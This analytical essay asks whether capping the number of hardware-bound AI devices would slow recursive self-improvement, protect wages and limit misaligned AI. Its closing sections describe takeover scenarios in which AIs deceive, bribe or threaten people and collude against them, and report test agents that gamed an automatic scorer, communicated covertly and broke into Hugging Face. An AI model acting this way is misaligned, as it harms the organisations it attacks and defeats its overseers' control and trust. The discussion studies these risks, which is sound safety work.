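Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If the number needed triples each time, to six and then eighteen, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce keeps growing.

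If each doubling of efficiency takes only 50% more papers than the last, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Each doubling is then quicker than the one before, and in the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop this sooner, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

The example assumes that every improvement enlarges the workforce. If the researcher is instead a device that can't use the improved software, it still writes one paper a month, so each doubling takes as many months as the number of papers it requires.

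| Doubling | Papers needed | Months with digital researchers | Months with one fixed device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 0.8 | 6.75 |
| Total | 16.25 | 5.5 | 16.25 |

Economists use an equation for the same idea. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the software and $L$ the amount of research labour. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$g=\theta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

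where $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help, and $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is below 1.

With digital AI, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so $L=hA$, where $h$ depends on the amount of hardware. Putting this into the equation gives

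$$g=\theta h^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, growth speeds up as the software improves, even without new chips. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows down.

If the devices can't take the improvement, better software doesn't add any researchers, and $L$ grows only as fast as factories and training places allow. Call that rate $n$. The growth rate of the software then changes according to

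$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt}=\lambda n-\beta g$$

When $g$ is above $\lambda n/\beta$, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows. When $g$ is below that value, growth speeds up. It therefore settles at

$$g=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n$$

If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.2 and the number of devices rises by 20% a year, software growth settles at 24% a year. With digital AI and the same ratio, each doubling of software would take about 89% as long as the one before (assuming $\lambda=1$). If the first doubling took a month, all the later ones would fit into about eight more months, though some physical limit would eventually stop them.

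The slowdown to 24% would be gradual. If software efficiency had been tripling every year before the cap took effect, it would still be growing by about 40% a year five years later, again with $\lambda=1$. A device cap might therefore prevent a runaway takeoff but still allow several years of fast progress.

The result also depends on how fast production grows. Dean expects output of AI chips to rise by about 65% a year until 2027 and by 25% afterwards, when the supply of silicon wafers becomes the limit. If the number of hardware-bound devices grew at those rates, software growth would settle at about 80% a year under the first rate and 30% under the second.

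### Upgrading a million devices

A cap that stops devices from improving at all is an extreme case, because people could usually retrain or replace them. Suppose a million devices are at work and developers can retrain 200,000 a year, as in the earlier example with 50,000 training places. Upgrading them all would take five years, which is also how long each device lasts.

Software would keep improving during the rollout. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that pace it would double ten times in five years, so the last devices to receive the original upgrade would get software about a thousandth as efficient as the newest version. A sensible developer would instead give each device the latest version when its turn came, but the typical device would still be two and a half years behind.

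Retraining would go faster if the upgraded devices taught the others. If the first 1,000 took the new course and the number of upgraded devices doubled every quarter, it would reach a million after ten doublings, or two and a half years. In the final quarter, though, about half the population would be students, and many of the rest would be teaching them.

The delay would fall to about three months if engineers could copy a master onto each device and correct the copy as quickly as in the earlier example. How much a device cap slows a takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether engineers solve the copying problem.

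Digital AI has delays too. Eth and Davidson list the months it can take to train a new model as one of the main obstacles to a software-only explosion. But a digital developer trains the new model once for its entire workforce, whereas in a hardware-bound population every device has to learn the new method after it is developed.

Some improvements would reach old devices without retraining. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how writing, printing and digital networks let people preserve what they learn and save others from repeating the work. Human researchers can't copy each other's brains, yet a useful statistical method can spread around the world in weeks. Hardware-bound AI researchers could exchange papers, data and computer programs in the same way. They would have much more trouble passing on a skill they can't put into words, or a new network design that doesn't fit the old chips.

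Upgraded devices would also be better researchers, but the figure of 24% a year ignores this because it counts every device as the same amount of labour. Once improvements reach the workforce, the feedback can start again. In the example with papers, suppose every upgrade takes a year of retraining, during which nobody writes papers. If each upgrade brings one doubling, successive doublings take 14, 13.5 and 13.1 months, and never less than 12, so the runaway becomes steady growth. If developers save up improvements and install several together, later upgrades can bring more doublings than earlier ones, so progress can still accelerate, but much more slowly than with digital AI.

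### How strong is the feedback?

Whether a device cap would prevent a runaway takeoff depends partly on whether digital AI would produce one. Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's estimates of how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort, a number that corresponds to $\lambda/\beta$. The last two columns below are calculated from this number, assuming fully automated digital research and $\lambda=1$.

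| Field | Estimated $\lambda/\beta$ | Each digital doubling, compared with the last | Yearly software growth with 20% more devices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | 16% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter | 22% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter | 28% |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 23% shorter | 32% |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter | 70% |

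Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. For computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant field in the table, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. The vision study also measured how efficiently models can be trained, while the number of copies depends on how efficiently they can be run. Eth and Davidson add that a preliminary analysis found a ratio at least as high for language models.

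Even if the ratio were below 1, the first year could still be dangerous. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

These estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. To assess the feedback that exists now, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three numbers: how much better software gets when research effort rises, how much more capable AI gets when software improves, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. If the product is above 1, progress in AI can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

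The first number is again $\lambda/\beta$. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate the second number at 6.5. The third must therefore be at least

$$\frac{1}{1\times6.5}\approx0.15$$

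which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

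$$\frac{\ln4}{16}\approx0.09$$

or about 9% a point, so the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too high, since people tend to overstate such gains and engineering is only part of research.

They also expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is decent evidence that feedback wasn't sustaining itself over the past two years, but weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do nearly all of the research.

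Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that bears more directly on the number of copies. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors. Human work cost about 2,500 dollars for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, then made almost no progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem. Still, if the pattern is general, adding copies soon stops helping unless the copies also become more capable, and a device cap would slow research less than the number of copies it prevents suggests.

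### Would more researchers help?

Testing research ideas takes a lot of computing power. In Dean's forecast, experiments use 35% of the leading developer's computing power by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, while running the AI researchers uses only 6%. He doesn't expect that 6% to grow, because there would already be plenty of researchers and too few chips for their experiments. If he is right, a developer of digital AI would leave unused most of the AI researchers it could run, and some of the researchers that a device cap removed would have had little to do.

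The size of the effect depends on how well computing power can replace labour. Cunningham and colleagues use the rule that if a developer spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the cost shows how strongly research effort responds to it. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If that share stayed the same whatever the size of the workforce, cutting research labour to a tenth would multiply research effort by

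$$10^{-1/3}\approx0.46$$

and cutting it to a thousandth, say from a million researchers to 1,000, would leave a tenth of the effort. This is only an illustration. The share could change a great deal over such large cuts, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure how well labour and computing power replace each other as inconclusive.

A digital takeoff could also run short of chips for training. Some new algorithms make large training runs more efficient but do little for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with

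$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $C$ is capability and $T$ is the computing power available for training. Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. They suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might learn to make better use of small training runs, so this need not stop progress. But the more a digital takeoff has to wait for hardware, the less difference a device cap makes.

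On the other hand, hardware-bound AI might slow experiments down. A researcher working with a digital model can save it half-trained, try ten changes from the same starting point, and discard the failures. Someone testing a new way to teach analog devices would need several devices for each change, to make sure the result didn't come from the quirks of one chip, and no device could return exactly to its earlier state. Even for the Cortical Labs team's very simple task, finding good pulse settings took thousands of hours. Researchers could run some tests in digital simulations, but only if the simulations captured the quirks that mattered.

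A device cap might also be too high to hold research back. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the staff of each leading American AI laboratory in the single-digit thousands, and Epoch AI estimated a total of about 10,000 across all of them. A cap of 200,000 hardware-bound researchers would allow twenty times that number. If they were as good as the best people in those laboratories, research would probably speed up considerably, even if a developer of digital AI could have run millions.

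How capable each device is may matter more than how many there are. In the discussion of devrandom's post, one commenter concludes from the results so far that 100,000 instances of GPT-4 working together would not be as intelligent as a GPT-7. A device cap doesn't limit how intelligent each device can become, so a few thousand devices that were much better at research than any person might start a takeoff that a million mediocre copies could not.

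### Ways around the cap

Automated factories would weaken the cap by raising $n$. If AI and robots could build the factories that make the devices, and more devices meant more labour for building factories, the number of devices could grow faster and faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research and each field of research helps the others. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to produce unlimited growth within six years.

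Six years is probably too short for a world with only hardware-bound AI. The simulation is calibrated to recent trends in digital AI, and a device cap would make it harder to fully automate software research quickly. But the number of devices would not necessarily keep growing slowly. Its growth depends on how much of the production still needs people, and capable devices could take over some of that work.

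Hardware-bound AI researchers could also get around the cap by designing AI that can be copied. Human researchers can't copy their brains, yet they built every digital model in use today, and an analog AI could write training programs for digital chips just as they do. Once one of the resulting models could do AI research as well as its designers, its developer could run copies on as many existing AI chips as it could obtain. The feedback loop of AI improving AI would then no longer have to wait for anyone to retrain the analog devices.

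The cap would then have delayed the takeoff only by the time it took to design that model. The delay could be long if digital versions of the same abilities needed far more power or chips than anyone could supply. It could also be long if governments restricted the use of large digital computers for this kind of research, but then the restriction would cause much of the delay.

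## Would a device cap protect human jobs and wages?

If all AI were hardware-bound, a device cap would protect most human jobs while devices were scarce, because their owners would use them only for the work that paid best. People already doing that work could still lose their jobs, and wages elsewhere would start to fall once there were enough devices to use for other work. At present a cap would probably make little difference, because what AI systems can do and how quickly employers adopt them seem to limit job losses more than the number of copies does.

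### One device, two jobs

Suppose a device can keep a company's books five times as fast as a person. Human bookkeepers earn 30 dollars an hour, so an hour of the device's bookkeeping is worth 150 dollars. The same device could do research worth 200 dollars an hour, so its owner would earn 50 dollars an hour less by using it for bookkeeping. While research posts are open, the device does research, and the bookkeepers keep their jobs and their wage even though the device is faster than they are.

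Once there are more devices than research posts, owners start renting the extra ones to accounting departments, and an employer can choose between one device and five people. If an hour of device time rents for $R$ dollars, an hour of human bookkeeping is worth at most

$$w=\frac{R}{5}$$

At a rent of 150 dollars an hour, an hour of human bookkeeping is still worth 30 dollars. But as more devices compete for the same bookkeeping work, the rent falls and the wage falls with it. Suppose a device costs 5 dollars an hour to run, including a share of what it cost to build and train. Once competition pushes the rent down to that level, an hour of human bookkeeping is worth 1 dollar. Most bookkeepers would leave long before then to look for other jobs, pushing down wages there too. The wage falls in this example because there are more devices, even though each device is no better at bookkeeping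 than before.

The cap also affects how quickly this happens. In the earlier example, developers trained 200,000 devices a year until the population settled at 1 million. Suppose there are 300,000 research posts and 6 million bookkeepers. A device that runs day and night at five times human speed does the work of 15 people on eight-hour shifts, so 400,000 devices could do all the bookkeeping. Devices would fill the research posts in a year and a half and take over bookkeeping in another two years. Copyable AI could be ready much sooner. OpenAI could probably run the equivalent of 7 million human workers in October 2025, enough to do all the bookkeeping as soon as a model learned the job, though employers would have needed time to start using it. If the device population settled at 250,000, the bookkeepers would never lose their jobs to devices, because there wouldn't be enough devices to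 fill even the research posts.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce either 1,000 dollars' worth of medical care or 2,000 dollars' worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can produce 200 dollars' worth of medical care. The computing power would produce 1,000 dollars less in medicine than in engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning each worker does the job they are best at relative to the other jobs they could do.

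In his 2026 repost of the essay, Smith clarified that the argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land for stables and people's time to look after them, and once there were motor vehicles, that land and time were more profitable in other uses. Smith worries that if owners could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He expects governments to prevent this, and he notes that chip production also has bottlenecks, such as the cost of factories, which doubles every four years.

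A device cap fits Smith's condition rather well. People don't need training places or analog chip factories to live, and at the thirty watts Hinton hoped for, a device would use less power than a human body. Hardware-bound AI might therefore use less of the resources that people and machines both need.

Smith's argument is less convincing about the level of wages. He says that no amount of AI would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer and so raises the value of AI's best uses. This is partly right. If owners in the bookkeeping example could move spare devices to a third job worth 100 dollars an hour, the rent would stop falling at 100 dollars until that job had all the devices it could use. Until then, anyone willing to do bookkeeping for 20 dollars an hour could continue. But the rent stays high only if demand for valuable work grows as fast as the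 number of devices. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that, though a device cap makes it more likely.

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection, that the principle implies some human labour will stay valuable but doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, goes further and argues that the model's simplifying assumptions fail when AI is strong enough. An article on Econlib agrees with Smith, arguing that people are short of time while AI is short of computing power, and that this difference will "keep humans in the picture". That argument doesn't establish what people would earn, which could be 30 dollars an hour or 1.

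### If machines can do every job

In the 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines eventually become able to replace any worker. While such machines are too expensive to use, cheaper computers make people more productive and wages rise. Once the machines are affordable, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, so at that stage wages do too, while the economy grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%.

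The model assumes that the number of machine workers can grow as fast as employers want. A device cap removes this assumption. If the total supply of labour, human and machine, grows at a rate $n$ and the rest of Hanson's simplest model stays the same, output grows at

$$g=\frac{0.017+0.25\,n}{0.48}$$

and wages grow at $g-n$. The 0.017 comes from better technology and cheaper ordinary computers, and the 0.25 is the weight of labour in production. The table applies this to several rates. They are continuous rates, so a 35% fall means that wages halve every two years.

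| Yearly growth in total labour | Growth in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, people only | 4.3% | 2.8% rise |
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1% rise |
| 7.4% | 7.4% | None |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.1% fall |
| 80%, no cap on machines | 45% | 35% fall |

Devices could multiply much faster than 7.4% a year without lowering the general level of wages, as long as they did only a small part of the world's work. If their number grew by 20% a year and the human workforce by 1.5%, total labour would grow by less than 7.4% a year until devices did about a third of all work. These figures depend on Hanson's choice of numbers, and they treat all workers alike. A single occupation such as bookkeeping could collapse much earlier.

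Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long run after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with enough computing power. A worker's wage then approaches

$$W=A\times \text{CEU}$$

where $A$ is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce and CEU, for "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to do the most demanding work that the person can do. This is the bookkeeping formula in a more general form. An hour of the bookkeeper's time saves a fifth of an hour of device time, so it is worth a fifth of the rent. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because the computing power it saves is useful elsewhere. But it stops rising with the economy, and the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards nothing as computing power grows.

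Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce what they produced before. An efficient economy can't gain from moving them, so they must already contribute at least that much where they are, and in a competitive market they are paid what they contribute.

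Much of the difference between Hanson's falling wages and Restrepo's result depends on whether anything else is scarce. In Hanson's model, doubling labour, computers and other capital less than doubles output, as if land or some other fixed resource were running short, whereas in Restrepo's it doubles output. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if people in the zone must compete with the AI economy for other finite resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Smith draws a similar condition from the fate of horses.

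Restrepo also compares two routes to this long run. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, machines take over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Employment in that task drops at once, and wages fall suddenly for people who have no other task to move to. If computing power is the obstacle, machines take over each task gradually and wages change without sudden jumps. Restrepo doesn't discuss hardware-bound AI, but a device cap would create the second situation. This comparison is probably the best published support for the idea that a cap would reduce the harm to workers.

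The cap could also indefinitely postpone the long run that Restrepo describes, because he assumes that computing resources grow without limit. In *Discussion*, their commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) describe its predictions as being about a world where these resources are abundant. If the number of devices levelled off while people still did most of the work, there would be no reason for workers' share of income to approach zero.

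### If some work stays human

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, allow for tasks that machines can't yet do. Each task in their model needs the others, so a shortage of one holds back the whole economy. Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital, which includes machines, and $L$ the amount of labour. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as

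$$\frac{K}{L}>\frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do ten-elevenths (about 91%) of all tasks. In an example where tasks strongly depend on each other, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of them. Once machines can do about 83%, wages fall by roughly 85%. A long period of rising wages is therefore poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

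Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In one, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, always leaving some for people, and wages keep rising. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years or within five, and wages collapse. In the fourth, AI suddenly masters a large group of tasks but people still do many others, and wages fall before recovering. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and the build-up of capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

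An extension of the model covers scarce computing power, where AI becomes able to do a group of tasks before anyone has built the hardware for them. People keep doing the work, but wages fall as hardware arrives and competes with them. Once machines have taken over the whole group, more hardware raises wages, because cheaper automated work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Hardware earns unusually high returns at first, and these fall as firms build more.

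Hardware-bound devices are an extreme example of capital that is hard to move between tasks, since a device trained for one job may need retraining for another. Korinek and Suh's result suggests that the effect of capping their number depends on the level of the cap. A low cap would prevent most of the fall in wages. A higher cap might stop the build-up of devices just after they had taken over most of the new tasks, which would leave wages near their lowest point and prevent the recovery.

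Protecting wages also reduces output. Korinek and Suh work out what a government would do in the 20-year scenario if it wanted wages to grow as fast as possible. It would start holding back automation in about year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output. The government in this exercise restricts which tasks machines may do, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a limit on the number of devices. But a cap tight enough to preserve human wages for decades would presumably also cause a large loss of output.

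### What limits job losses now

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the cost of having a person and an AI do the same coding task. An hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10, if it could do it.

Such a large gap suggests that GPT-5 was unable to do most of the work, or that employers were slow to adopt it. If employers had wanted to replace many more engineers but couldn't get enough instances, they would have bid up the price of AI until it approached the cost of employing people. The gap is not proof, because competition between developers also keeps prices down.

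The number of instances would matter much more if AI were capable enough to replace people. Epoch AI points out that 7 million digital workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than that. Even an AI that could fully replace people would not have caused explosive economic growth with so few instances. *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 chip can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, so the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could have done the work of 8 million people. Even if AI had mastered every office job, those chips could have replaced fewer than 1% of the world's knowledge workers, who number about a billion.

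This limit is changing quickly for digital AI. *Compute as People* projects that if the cost of running models keeps falling at least tenfold a year, the chips will be able to cover 10% of knowledge work in 2026 and all of it in 2027. Many of the savings come from better software, which would take longer to reach devices that each need retraining.

Employment data from 2026 also suggest that, for now, AI's ability and adoption matter more than the number of instances. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

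The 19% fall is relative to less exposed occupations. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026) adds that the gap seems to come mainly from fewer hires, not more layoffs, and that the data don't establish that AI caused it.

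Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in American survey data and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike in the summer of 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both studies may be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

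French data fit this reading. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Yet firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people overall as other firms.

One of the clearest declines in employment is in call centres. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports a Goldman Sachs finding that call-centre employment in the United States is 39% below its historical trend, though the bank doesn't attribute the whole fall to AI. Call-centre work pays modestly, but much of it follows written procedures, which language models handle well. If a shortage of instances were the main limit on replacing workers, AI should replace the best-paid work first, but developers evidently have enough chips to serve customers who use it for work worth far less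 than an engineer's.

### Who loses first, and who gains

Under a tight device cap, owners would use devices for the work that earned the most per hour, which depends on the human wage and on how many people one device can replace. If researchers earn 50 dollars an hour and a device works four times as fast, replacing them earns 200 dollars an hour. If bookkeepers earn 30 dollars an hour and a device works five times as fast, replacing them earns only 150 dollars, so their jobs are safe for the moment. If they earned 45 dollars, replacing them would earn 225 dollars an hour, and they would lose their jobs before the researchers. When devices have the same speed advantage in every task, owners would automate the best-paid tasks first.

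In Restrepo's model, among the tasks a given worker can do, machines first take over those that need the least computing power. A lawyer might therefore lose document review well before courtroom argument. Highly paid people would be the first to face competition from scarce devices, but many would still have other work to move to.

The cap would also make device owners rich. A device that earned 200 dollars an hour around the clock and cost 5 dollars an hour to run would bring in about 1.7 million dollars a year after costs. Without a cap, competition would push the hourly rent towards 5 dollars, and most of the benefit would go to customers, who could buy five hours' worth of bookkeeping for 5 dollars instead of 150. A cap keeps that price high by making devices scarce, which protects bookkeepers' wages but also lets owners charge far more than their devices cost to run.

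Smith worries about this kind of inequality even if most people keep their jobs. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing power through a universal payment, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Either idea could apply to hardware-bound devices, though a heavy tax on the rent would discourage people from building more of them.

Without such a tax, earning 1.7 million dollars a year from each device would give developers a strong reason to pay for more factories, more training places and research into copying what a device has learned. Korinek and Suh expect high returns on computing hardware to fade for this reason. A device cap would protect wages for long only if developers couldn't overcome it by spending more.

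## Would a device cap keep a misaligned population small?

A device cap would make it less likely that nearly every AI in use was misaligned at once, and it would slow the growth of any misaligned group. But if developers trained thousands of devices separately, some would almost certainly turn out misaligned, and a few would be enough to cause some kinds of harm. The cap would also do little to contain a misaligned device that could use ordinary digital AI.

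### The argument from numbers

In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks who would win if AIs turned against people, leaving aside why they might. He argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could win, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. Other writers had concentrated on superintelligence, meaning AI so capable that it could invent decisive weapons or manipulate almost anyone.

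Karnofsky begins with the several hundred million copies that a developer could run on its training chips. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which might soon bring the population into the billions. If each had the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, their economy could become as large as the human one. He compares this to a population of skilled people on another planet, about as large as the Earth's and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone.

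People could switch off the servers, but he doubts that this would be enough. Misaligned AIs might behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as most rebels wait for a revolution instead of fighting alone. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into providing a safe site for their servers, or hide their work inside a company's own data centres. The AIs of competing companies would not restrain each other if they preferred to cooperate against people.

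Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are misaligned and work together. Given that assumption, a device cap removes much of what makes his scenario alarming, which is the huge population on the first day and its rapid growth. But only the misaligned AIs are a threat, and the total population sets only an upper limit on their number. Their number also depends on whether one fault affects many AIs at once and on how fast a misaligned group can add members.

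### One bad training run or ten thousand

Suppose a million AIs are in use and every training run has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of producing a misaligned AI. If all the AIs are copies of one digital model, there is a 1% chance that all million are misaligned and a 99% chance that none are. If they are hardware-bound devices, each trained separately, and their faults are unrelated, about 10,000 will be misaligned.

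The average is 10,000 in both cases, but the spread around it is very different. For $N$ AIs that each have a chance $p$ of being misaligned, the standard deviation of the number misaligned is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two AIs chosen at random. It is 0 if they go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. For the separately trained devices, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the number misaligned will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. For copies of one model, $\rho$ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 100,000.

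A world with several digital models falls between these extremes. If there are 100 separately trained models with 10,000 copies each, the chance that at least one group is misaligned is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$$

Two AIs picked at random are then copies of the same model about 1% of the time, so the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 10,000.

The safest arrangement depends on how many misaligned AIs it takes to cause the harm. The table gives the chance that there are at least that many.

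| Misaligned AIs needed | Copies of one model | 100 models with 10,000 copies each | Separately trained devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 20,000 | 1% | 26% | Practically zero |
| 500,000 | 1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Karnofsky's scenario belongs in the bottom row, since his AIs win by outnumbering people. Separate training is a strong protection against that. But if a thousand misaligned AIs could cause a disaster, separate training makes things much worse, because it raises the chance of having that many from 1% to near certainty.

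Lowering the cap reduces the number of misaligned devices only in proportion. A cap of 100,000 devices would leave about 1,000 misaligned ones. Even with 69 devices, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about half, so no cap that allowed a useful workforce would protect against harm that a single AI could do.

Separate training could also make monitoring more reliable, an advantage the table leaves out. If 10,000 devices are misaligned, people could use some of the 990,000 aligned ones to watch the rest. When a developer of digital AI uses copies of a model to monitor other copies, the monitors have the same fault as the copies they watch. The aligned devices would still have to recognise the misaligned ones, which might be difficult if the misaligned ones were careful to hide their misalignment.

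However, a digital model is much cheaper to test than a million separate devices. A developer can spend months examining one copy, and most of what it learns applies to the rest. A test that catches 99% of misaligned AIs would reduce the chance that the digital model is misaligned from 1% to 0.01%, and the number of misaligned devices from 10,000 to 100. But the developer would have to test each device separately, so it would probably use a cheaper test on them. If that test caught only 90%, 1,000 misaligned devices would remain.

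### Shared teachers and shared methods

Faults in separately trained devices may not be independent, because the cheapest ways to train many devices give them something in common. In the earlier example, a developer avoided a slow start by using 250,000 copies of one digital model as teachers. If that model is misaligned, every device has a misaligned teacher.

Suppose the teacher has a 1% chance of being misaligned, and half the pupils of a misaligned teacher adopt its aims. If the teacher is aligned, 0.5% of the pupils become misaligned independently. In a population of a million devices, there is then a 99% chance that about 5,000 are misaligned and a 1% chance that about 500,000 are. The average is still close to 10,000. But this population has the weaknesses of both extremes, because it nearly always contains a few thousand misaligned devices and has a small chance of being half misaligned.

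Devices that teach each other produce families instead, each descended from one original device. If 1,000 originals grow to a million devices by teaching, each family has about 1,000 members. If pupils always adopt their teacher's aims and never go wrong in other ways, a 1% fault rate among the originals produces about ten misaligned families, or 10,000 devices in total. Members of a family would share the same aims, so they would probably cooperate more easily than 10,000 devices with unrelated faults.

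Shared data and exercises can have a similar effect without any teacher. If a training exercise rewards cheating, a million devices can each learn to cheat from it separately. A shared training method can also have this effect. The 1% could mean that a sound method fails by bad luck once in a hundred runs, or that there is a 1% chance the standard method is flawed and produces misaligned AI nearly every time. In the second case, devices that all learned by that method would be about as correlated as copies.

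A digital population is less uniform than the simple model assumes. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI's objectives come from its instructions and accumulated memories as well as its training. Copies of a model share the training but may have very different instructions and memories.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence of how large numbers of nearly identical AIs behave comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found in the agents' records.

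OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant each to work alone. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and many agents given these looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, most of them to find out how the scorer worked.

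About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the other 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Almost all of these agents therefore had the same weights, but they did not all act the same way. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. These percentages cover all the models in the test, so the share of the internal model's instances that joined could be higher or lower.

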